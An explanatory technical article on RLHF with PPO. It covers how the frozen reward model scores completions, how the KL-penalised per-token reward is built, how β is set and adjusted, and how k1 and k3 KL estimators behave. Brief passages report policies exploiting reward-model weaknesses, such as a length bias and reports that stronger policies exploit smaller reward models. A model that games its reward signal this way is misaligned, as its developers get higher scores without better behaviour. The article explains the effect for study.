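# The frozen reward model in PPO: how the KL-penalised reward is built and why its scores become unreliable as the policy changes

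## The models involved and the order in which they are trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write a rule for one, such as summarising a text or replying helpfully to a question. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number for each (the reward), and has its parameters adjusted so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train beforehand to predict human choices. The best-known early systems adjusted the language model's parameters with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017.

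In an early demonstration of RLHF on language, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. OpenAI then used much the same method to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions, and later to train ChatGPT.

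Developers freeze the reward model before PPO begins and use it only to compute scores, while the language model changes with every update. Late in a run, the reward model is scoring text from a version of the language model that did not exist when people made the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Next-token probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, appends it and computes the next distribution, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token. The text it writes in answer to a prompt is a completion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a completion y, given a prompt x, as a product over its T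 tokens:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which in this case are tokens.

The product of several hundred such probabilities is usually too small to handle comfortably, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the completion is "Paris.", which has three tokens: the word, the full stop and the end-of-sequence token. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole completion has probability 0.36. Its natural log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

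Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues documents well but answers questions unreliably. Given the question about France, it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good completions and adjust the parameters to raise the log-probability of each completion token. Training does this by reducing the loss, which is minus the log-probability and usually leaves out the prompt tokens. For "Paris.", the loss starts at 1.02 and shrinks as the three probabilities rise. According to Lambert, this stage used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT and about a million for Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024.

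Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT loss treats every departure from the example text the same way, whether it is a serious error, such as an invented fact, or a harmless choice between synonyms. Human comparisons can distinguish the two, because a person who sees both versions will reject the one with the invented fact.

### Training the reward model on comparisons

For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from several sources, including the SFT model, the current policy and the human author. They showed paid labelers two summaries at a time and asked which was better. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a model of this data has to allow for reasonable people choosing differently.

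The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons. It gives each item a single number and makes the probability of preferring one item to another depend only on the difference between their numbers. In RLHF the number is the reward model's score, r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for the reward model's parameters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_φ(x, A) − r_φ(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

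The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. Training then minimises minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice the labeler actually made:

loss = −log σ(r_φ(x, preferred) − r_φ(x, rejected))

In the earlier question about France, a labeler prefers "Paris." to "France is a country in Europe.", and a partly trained reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the difference would have been −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31.

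Each training step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to the size of the loss's slope, which is 1 − σ(difference), where the difference is the preferred score minus the rejected score. The slope's size is 0.27 when the model ranks the pair correctly by a difference of 1, and 0.73 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same amount. Once the difference reaches 3, it is below 0.05, and the pair has little further effect on the model.

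The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. A score therefore has no natural zero and means little on its own. After training the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues set a zero by shifting its outputs so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

### The four networks during PPO

By this point, two networks have been trained, the SFT model and the reward model. PPO needs four networks in memory, all derived from the SFT model. The table shows the arrangement that Stiennon and colleagues used.

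| Network | Starts from | During PPO | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, π_θ | SFT model | trained | a probability for each possible next token |
| Reference policy, π_ref | SFT model | frozen | the same kind of probabilities, for comparison |
| Reward model, r_φ | SFT model with a new output layer, then training on comparisons | frozen | one score for a prompt and completion |
| Value function | reward model | trained | at each token, a prediction of the reward still to come |

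The policy is the model that developers intend to release. It is identical to the reference policy on the first step and moves away from it during training. The reference policy must stay frozen because the training program uses it as the starting point for measuring how far the policy has moved. If the reference policy changed along with the policy, the measured distance would stay near zero however much both had changed.

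The reward model stays frozen for a more practical reason. Training it requires human comparisons, and nobody compares the thousands of completions that the PPO loop produces. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between labelling large batches and retraining, so developers can update the reward model if they stop and collect new comparisons, but it does not change within a single PPO run.

The value function reduces noise. A single score for a whole completion gives little information about which tokens were responsible for it, so the algorithm measures each token against the value function's running prediction. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value function's parameters entirely separate from the policy's, because if they were shared, early updates to the value function could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. They made the policy, value function and reward model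 the same size, so a run with a 6.7-billion-parameter policy involved about 27 billion parameters, including the reference copy.

That overhead is one reason Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value function, is popular. GRPO samples several completions for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts the reduction in training memory and compute at roughly half.

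### KL divergence

The standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: let the policy write many completions, take for each the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference policy (the log-ratio), and average. As a formula, with the sum running over all possible completions:

D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) × log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

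In a simple example, a prompt allows only two completions, "yes" and "no", and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2. The log-ratio for "yes" is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and for "no" it is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios weighted by the policy's current probabilities, which is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. Although individual log-ratios can be negative, this average cannot be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

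The order of the two distributions matters. The same example gives 0.22 if the reference policy's probabilities are used as the weights. RLHF weights by the policy's probabilities, which is practical because the training loop already samples completions from the policy. Summing over every possible completion of a real prompt is infeasible, but averaging the log-ratios of those samples estimates the divergence with little extra computation. This weighting also makes the penalty lopsided. It is limited when the policy stops producing some of the reference policy's completions, but very large when the policy often writes text to which the reference policy assigns almost no probability.

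PPO in RLHF then aims for a high average score minus a charge for this distance:

average of r_φ(x, y) − β × D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Lowering it lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its completions from becoming too different from those on which the reward model was trained.

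### One pass through the loop

With the four networks loaded, each round of PPO runs as follows.

1. **Sample.** The program takes a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a completion for each, such as "Paris."
2. **Score.** The reward model processes each prompt with its finished completion and returns one number.
3. **Penalise.** The policy and the reference policy each compute log-probabilities for the tokens already written. The program multiplies the log-ratio by β and subtracts the result from the reward, token by token.
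4. **Estimate advantages.** The value function predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. The program uses these predictions and the rewards that arrived to estimate how much better or worse each token turned out than expected, which is the token's advantage.
5. **Update.** The optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less so. PPO usually takes several such steps on one batch, and it clips the objective to discourage large changes. The optimiser also trains the value function to predict better.
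6. **Repeat.** The changed policy writes completions for the next batch of prompts.

People take no part in any of the six steps. Their judgments affect these steps only through the reward model, so PPO reinforces a completion that gets a high score by mistake as strongly as one that deserves the same score.

### Where the arrangement stands in 2026

By 2026, published recipes often use PPO and the learned preference model in separate parts of training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that open-source developers largely abandoned value functions after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, but that interest has since revived. In its comparison of more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally led when each update used few samples, and GRPO tended to catch up as batches grew. PPO is now used to train agents, models that act through software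 tools over many steps, on long tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) adopts it for coding agents. The developer Z.ai switched its GLM-5.2 model from GRPO to PPO because, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, its team had split long attempts into pieces that were hard to average. *T1* (2026) reports that a terminal agent trained with GRPO solved 46 of 89 held-out tasks at both step 10 and step 20, and that its developers then settled on PPO. Where a test or a known answer can show whether an output is correct, that check can replace the reward model, and Lambert notes that many such recipes also drop the KL penalty. Learned reward models are still used where no such check exists, though often in a different form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes GRPO training with rule-based checks for easily verified tasks and, for the rest, a generative reward model, which reasons in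 text before giving a verdict and which DeepSeek keeps training together with the policy. NVIDIA kept RLHF as the last reinforcement learning stage in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For the chat training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it built a larger generative reward model because it had found that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller one. Generative reward models with reasoning had reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained.

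## How the frozen reward model scores a completion

The reward model takes the prompt and the completion as one sequence of tokens. It needs the prompt because the same completion can be a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another.

### From tokens to one number

At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that depends on that token and all the tokens before it. In an 8-billion-parameter model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. The last layer of an ordinary language model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers remove that layer and add a linear head, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias:

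number at token t = w · h_t + b

The head starts with random weights, and training on comparisons adjusts them along with the rest of the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes this as the typical design, in sizes from 350 million to about 70 billion parameters.

The head produces a number at every token, but the program keeps only the one at the end-of-sequence token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's summarisation work with open models and lists the numbers for one summary. Its first four tokens, "Be", "en", "with" and "GF", get −4.87, −4.47, −5.85 and −4.99. The closing words "leave", "me" and "alone" get −4.63, −3.93 and −1.83, and the question mark gets 0.24. The end-of-sequence token gets 0.65, which is the summary's score.

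The training loss uses only the numbers at the end tokens of the two completions, so training never gives the other positions a target. The end token is also the only position where the hidden state can reflect the whole completion. The earlier numbers are therefore not a running score of a summary that starts badly and improves. Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative, whichever policy wrote the text and whichever reward model scored it.

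Some designs read the score from other positions. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), OpenAI's 2019 code always sampled a fixed number of tokens and took the score at the last one. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the hidden state at the end of the answer with an average over all the answer's tokens. Either choice can work as long as training and scoring use the same positions.

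### Completions without an end token

The policy can reach its length limit, which was 53 tokens for Huang and colleagues, without producing an end token. The reward model's last number is then one that had no target in training, so the program ignores it and gives the completion a fixed score of −1.

Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues used the same rule. The rule goes back at least to 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an OpenAI study that trained models to continue stories and to summarise. They gave a score of −1 to any story continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24, and to any summary without a newline between tokens 55 and 75.

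The rule also encourages the policy to finish in time, but only if a finished completion would score above −1. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a 6.9-billion-parameter (6.9B) reward model gave −3.42 to a finished summary from an SFT model and 2.87 to one from a PPO model. A score of −1 for failing to stop would be a bonus compared with the SFT summary's score, but a heavy penalty compared with the PPO summary's. The rule therefore becomes more effective as the policy's scores rise.

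It helps if the SFT model has already learned to end its summaries. Huang and colleagues warn against the common practice of using the end token as the padding token, which fills out short sequences so that all sequences in a batch have the same length. SFT ignores padding, so it then ignores the real end tokens too, and the model often keeps writing past the point where the summary should end.

### Why dropout is off

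Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero during training, which helps prevent overfitting. If it were active in the reward model during scoring, the same completion would get a different score on each pass. Dropout in the policy would make its log-probabilities vary in the same way, so the log-ratio would be noisy even when the policy and the reference policy were identical, and PPO's update ratio would differ from 1 before the policy had changed. Huang and colleagues therefore disable dropout in SFT, reward model training and PPO.

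With dropout off, a frozen reward model gives a completion almost exactly the same score every time. For example, when Huang and colleagues put the padding on the left of the sequence instead of the right, the 6.9B model's scores shifted by only about 0.0005 on average.

### Setting the zero

Stiennon and colleagues made the human-written summaries average a score of 0. Huang and colleagues did the same by computing the mean score of those summaries and adjusting the head's bias to cancel it.

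Ziegler and colleagues also fixed the spread. They adjusted the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on completions from the pretrained model. Hugging Face gives the formula from their code, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores:

adjusted score = g × raw score + b, with g = 1/σ and b = −μ/σ

If the raw scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, then g is 0.5 and b is −1.5, so a raw score of 5 becomes 1.

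Both methods apply the same shift to every prompt, but the comparisons leave a separate constant free for each one. Labelers compare only completions of the same prompt, so any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt alone cancels:

[r_φ(x, A) + c(x)] − [r_φ(x, B) + c(x)] = r_φ(x, A) − r_φ(x, B)

A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore not evidence that the first answer is better. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its effect on later training, rather than by its raw scores.

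PPO can tolerate the unknown constant because it subtracts a baseline, the value function's prediction. Suppose two completions of one prompt score 1 and 3, and two completions of another score 11 and 13. With baselines of 2 and 12, the differences are −1 and +1 for each pair, so PPO learns the same thing from both. If the prediction is poor, part of the constant remains and adds noise to the updates, but on average it doesn't favour any completion of a prompt because it raises all their scores equally.

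The missing-end-token rule is an exception because it assigns a fixed score of −1 regardless of the prompt. This is a severe penalty if the reward model gives every completion of a prompt a high score, but if it gives them all low scores, −1 may be better than any finished answer would get.

### The scale and β

Multiplying the scores does matter, because PPO weighs them against the KL penalty. If every score doubles and β stays the same, the objective becomes

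2 × r_φ − β × KL = 2 × (r_φ − (β/2) × KL)

so the run behaves as if the developer had halved β, although the ranking of completions is the same as before.

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring completion. Reward models trained on the same data can still differ in the spread of their scores. On the validation comparisons of Huang and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.66 for the 1B model, 1.36 for the 2.8B model and 1.91 for the 6.9B model. They used β = 0.05 with all three, so relative to the spread of the scores, the KL penalty was about 40% stronger for the 2.8B model than for the 6.9B model. Setting the variance of the scores to 1, as Ziegler and colleagues did, makes values of β easier to compare, but a difference of 1 then no longer corresponds to a 73% chance.

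OpenAI's 2019 code also whitens rewards during PPO, which means it rescales them in each minibatch (the portion of a batch used for one update) to have a standard deviation of 1 without changing their mean. Huang and colleagues ran PPO with and without this step. With whitening, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so most of the difference in preference seems to come from length.

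### Accuracy before PPO begins

Developers measure a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of training. The model is right when it gives the higher score to the completion that the labeler preferred, and guessing would be right half the time. Huang and colleagues trained each size four times and report these averages, overall and for the labelling batches with the lowest and highest accuracy:

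| Reward model | All validation comparisons | Lowest batch | Highest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 50.8% | 77.1% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 63.4% | 77.1% |

On its worst batch, the 1B model did no better than chance. The validation set is demanding because it contains 241 pairings of the policies that wrote the summaries, compared with 47 in the training set, so much of the text comes from unfamiliar sources.

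Some of the errors also come from comparisons where labelers had only a weak preference. Labelers recorded their confidence from 1 to 9, and the 6.9B model was most accurate at the ends of the scale (79.5% at 1 and 76.5% at 9) and least accurate near the middle (58.9% at 4 and 58.1% at 6). Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and found the high accuracy there puzzling. A simpler reading is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. The results include no comparisons marked 5, which would be the neutral point on such a scale.

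When Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on summaries of news articles, the 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). Similar overall agreement can hide a consistent bias. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. PPO can exploit a consistent preference for length much more easily than random errors.

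Newer reward models do better, but how much better depends on the test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model in its results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on rejecting off-topic answers but only 66.3% on checking precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

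Reward models are less accurate when tested on human preference or individual taste. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares published models on pairs that people had judged. Most of the conventional reward models agreed with the human choice between 59% and 65% of the time, and the best reached 70.6%. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs, and picked the right answer from four 49% of the time.

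A reward model with a higher benchmark score does not guarantee a better policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same starting policy. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When the reward model was built on a different base model, the resulting policies were much worse, and several of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. PPO depends on how the reward model scores the texts that one particular policy writes, which accuracy on a fixed set of texts does not measure.

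### Why developers freeze the reward model

One apparent remedy is to keep training the reward model while the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs once before PPO and 19 more times during the run, each time with a new head on the original language model and all the labels collected so far. Labelers judged fresh samples from the current policy throughout, and PPO paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

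This helped on summarisation but was hard to run. Labelling, reward model training and PPO ran as one distributed system, so a bug in any part stopped the whole process. Debugging one component was also difficult while the others kept changing, so the researchers often switched to a fixed dataset to find a fault and then switched back. Label quality suffered too, because labels had to arrive quickly. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model.

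They also tried training the reward model and the policy as one network with shared parameters, hoping to keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. But the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy trained on 2 million completions. With so little data by comparison, keeping the reward model accurate required many passes over the same labels, which led to overfitting.

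Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, which means collecting comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it, and running PPO to the end before collecting comparisons of the new policy's completions. Researchers can then test each stage separately, and the labelling company has time to remove bad labels before anyone trains on them. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach the following year.

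## Combining the score with the KL penalty, token by token

PPO does not train on the frozen reward model's score alone. The program first subtracts a penalty that depends on how much more probable the completion is under the policy than under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues defined the combined reward as:

R(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) − β × log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The logarithm is the log-ratio for one completion. Its average over completions sampled from the policy is the KL divergence, so maximising the average of R is the same as maximising the PPO objective given earlier.

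In the story-continuation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty kept completions varied and within the reward model's range, and it was also part of the task. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

### One penalty per token

The log-ratio splits into one part for each token. By the chain rule of probability, a completion's log-probability under either model is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Subtracting one sum from the other gives a log-ratio for each token, δ_t, which is the policy's log-probability for token t minus the reference policy's. The log-ratio of the whole completion is δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T, so the program can charge each token for its own part and add the score at the end:

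reward at token t = −β × δ_t, for every token before the last

reward at the last token = r_φ(x, y) − β × δ_T

Suppose a completion has four tokens, the reward model gives it a score of 1.5, and β is 0.05:

| Token | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.01 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 1.2 | −0.06 |
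| 4 (end token) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 1.50 |
| Whole completion | −1.9 | −3.9 | 2.0 | 1.40 |

The formula for the whole completion gives the same total: 1.5 − 0.05 × 2.0 = 1.40. The policy gives this completion a probability of about 0.15 and the reference policy about 0.02. The policy has become 7.4 times as likely to write it, and the KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.10 as a result.

Huang and colleagues show the same pattern in a real summary. The end token has a reward of 4.50 from the reward model, and the values at all other tokens are KL penalties.

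Subtracting the whole penalty at the end would give the same total. Subtracting it token by token gives PPO more precise information, because it shows where the policy's probabilities differed from the reference policy's. In the example, they differed most at token 3 and not at all at token 4.

The two models also assign log-probabilities to any padding after the end token, which would produce meaningless penalties. The PPO code in Lambert's textbook therefore uses a mask to exclude those positions when it adds up the rewards.

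### Why one token earns a bonus

Token 2 has a positive reward because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference policy does. Its log-ratio is therefore negative, and subtracting it increases the reward.

On average, such bonuses can't outweigh the penalties, because the policy seldom writes the tokens that receive them. In the earlier example with two possible completions, the reference policy gave "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, while the policy gave them 0.8 and 0.2. With β at 0.05, the KL term subtracts about 0.023 from the reward for "yes" and adds 0.046 to the reward for "no". The policy writes "yes" four times as often, so the term lowers the reward by about 0.01 on average. The penalty therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. If the policy wrote "no" more often, its probabilities would move closer to the reference policy's and the bonus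 would shrink to zero.

Each token's penalty also has two parts:

−β × δ_t = −β × log π_θ + β × log π_ref

The term with π_θ is always positive or zero, and it is larger for tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. It encourages variety, and reinforcement learning researchers call it an entropy bonus. The term with π_ref is always negative or zero, and it is more negative for tokens to which the reference policy assigns low probability. The two terms are +0.025 and −0.075 for token 1, and +0.05 and −0.04 for token 2.

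Bonuses are guaranteed not to outweigh penalties on average only if the tokens are sampled from the same distribution used to compute the log-ratio. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes the most probable tokens even more probable. Ziegler and colleagues built the temperature into the initial model by dividing its logits by the temperature, so they sampled from the same distribution that they used in the penalty.

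### The penalty is a constant during the update

After the policy generates a batch of completions, the program records each token's log-probability under both models and calculates the rewards. PPO then makes several passes over the batch (four in the runs of Ziegler and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues) without recalculating the rewards. If the first pass lowers the policy's log-probability for token 1 from −0.5 to −0.7, the log-ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.8, but the token's reward stays at −0.05. The penalty reflects the updated policy only when the program calculates rewards for the next batch.

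In PPO, the program also applies a stop-gradient to the penalty, which means that it treats the penalty as a fixed number, just as it treats the reward model's score. Without the stop-gradient, the optimiser could adjust the policy's parameters using the gradient of the log-ratio, which describes how the log-ratio changes as those parameters change. Instead, the penalty affects the policy only by changing each token's advantage, the estimate of how well the token turned out. A token with a negative advantage becomes less probable, whether the cause is a low score or a high penalty.

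### What β means

With natural logarithms, the log-ratio is measured in nats. If β is 0.05, each nat subtracts 0.05 from the reward, so an increase of 1 in the score offsets 20 nats.

Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would strike the best possible balance between score and penalty:

π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r_φ(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the products still need rescaling to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives two completions a probability of 0.5 each and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With β at 0.05, the difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so the best policy produces the higher-scoring completion 88% of the time. The KL term then cancels the difference in scores. The first completion has a reward of 1.0 − 0.028 and the second 0.9 + 0.072, which both come to 0.972, so changing the policy further can't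 raise the expected reward.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 0.1 means only a 52.5% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring completion. At a typical β, the best policy therefore turns a slight preference into a strong one, and it amplifies small errors in the scores in the same way.

Training can stop well short of this policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested a 124-million-parameter model on a task where the reward was a known sentiment classifier, so they could estimate the best possible reward at each distance from the starting model. After 2 million continuations, the policy's reward was still well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

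The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the same β penalises long completions more. If the average log-ratio is 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.05, the penalty is about 0.13 for a 53-token summary and about 2.6 for a 1,024-token answer.

### Values of β in published runs

Ziegler and colleagues used a larger β for news articles than for Reddit posts, and Huang and colleagues chose a value between the two. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give more recent values in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained models on problems with checkable answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

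| Run | Source of the reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | reward model, variance set to 1 | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | reward model, variance set to 1 | 0.03 |
| Huang and colleagues, Reddit summaries | reward model, mean set to 0 | 0.05 |
| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | check of the final answer | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 |
| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous training | check of the final answer | 0.005 |

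These β values are not directly comparable, because their effect depends on the reward scale and the completion length. At β = 1, a total log-ratio of 1 nat cancels the whole reward for a correct answer, even if the nat is spread over 1,000 tokens.

### Adjusting β during training

Fixing β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy but not how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

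error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the error is 0.5. The controller caps the error at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the measured divergence is 5.7 nats, the error is −0.05 and β falls by 0.5%.

The limit prevents one unusual batch from changing β sharply, but large changes can still build up. At 2% per update, β doubles after 35 consecutive increases. The story-continuation runs had 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 batches, which was more than enough for β to double.

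The researchers set the target at 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for positive ones. These continuations had 24 tokens, so 6 nats is an average of 0.25 nats per token. An average log-ratio of 6 means that a whole continuation is typically about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy.

A controller also makes training depend much less on the scale of the scores. If the scores were twice as large, the policy would move further at first, and the controller would raise β until the divergence returned to the target.

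### Two estimators of the divergence

The log-ratio of a sampled token is only an estimate of the divergence, and often a noisy one. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared ways to get a better estimate from the same samples. Researchers now call the two most common estimators k1 and k3:

k1 = δ

k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ

The estimator k1 is the log-ratio δ from the four-token example, and k3 adds e^(−δ) − 1 to it. The term e^(−δ) is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy is exactly 1, because multiplying it by the policy's probabilities leaves the reference policy's probabilities, which sum to 1. The added part therefore averages to zero, so k3 has the same average as k1.

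For "yes" and "no", k1 is 0.47 and −0.92, while k3 is 0.10 and 0.58. Weighted by the policy's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, both average 0.19, which is the true divergence. The k3 values are never negative and are closer together, so an average over a few samples is less noisy. The two can differ widely for a single completion. In the four-token example, k1 adds up to 2.0 and k3 to 0.89.

The simple average of k1 can even be negative, although the true divergence never is. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce the noise in another way. At each position, their estimator averages the log-ratio over every possible next token instead of using only the one the policy sampled.

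If k1 stays below zero over a large batch, the tokens probably did not come from the distribution that the program is scoring. The estimator k3 does not give this warning. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is non-negative on tokens from any source but estimates the divergence only on tokens sampled from the policy.

### Placing the penalty in the reward or in the loss

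PPO for RLHF traditionally subtracts k1 from the reward and treats it as a constant. GRPO usually adds k3 to the loss and differentiates it directly. Both estimators equal the KL divergence on average, but the gradient depends on both the estimator and whether it is in the reward or the loss.

The policy's parameters affect the average penalty in two ways. They change how often the policy writes each completion, and they change the estimator's value for a given completion. If k(y) is the value of either estimator for completion y, and ∇ stands for the gradient, the full gradient is:

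∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) × k(y) = Σ_y π_θ(y) × k(y) × ∇log π_θ(y) + Σ_y π_θ(y) × ∇k(y)

The sum that contains k(y) is the sampling term, and the sum that contains ∇k(y) is the direct term. A penalty in the reward produces only the sampling term, because the stop-gradient removes the direct term. A penalty in the loss produces only the direct term, because the program cannot differentiate through the random choice of tokens.

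For k1, the direct term is zero. The reference policy is frozen, so the gradient of k1 is just ∇log π_θ(y), and its average is:

Σ_y π_θ(y) × ∇log π_θ(y) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total amount. The sampling term is therefore the entire gradient. As a result, k1 in the reward gives a gradient that is correct on average (unbiased), even with PPO's stop-gradient. When k1 is placed in the loss instead, its average gradient is zero, so it adds noise to the updates without pulling the policy towards the reference policy.

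The "yes" and "no" example shows this in numbers. Suppose the policy has a single parameter, z, and gives "yes" the probability σ(z), which is currently 0.8. Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of "yes" at a rate of 0.2 and decreases that of "no" at a rate of 0.8.

- With k1 in the reward, the average gradient is 0.8 × 0.47 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.92) × (−0.8) = 0.22. This is the true gradient. It is positive, so the divergence grows as z rises, and the optimiser lowers z.
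- With k1 in the loss, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0.
- With k3 in the loss, it is 0.30. The optimiser moves z in the right direction but by a different amount.
- With k3 in the reward, it is −0.08, which has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference policy.

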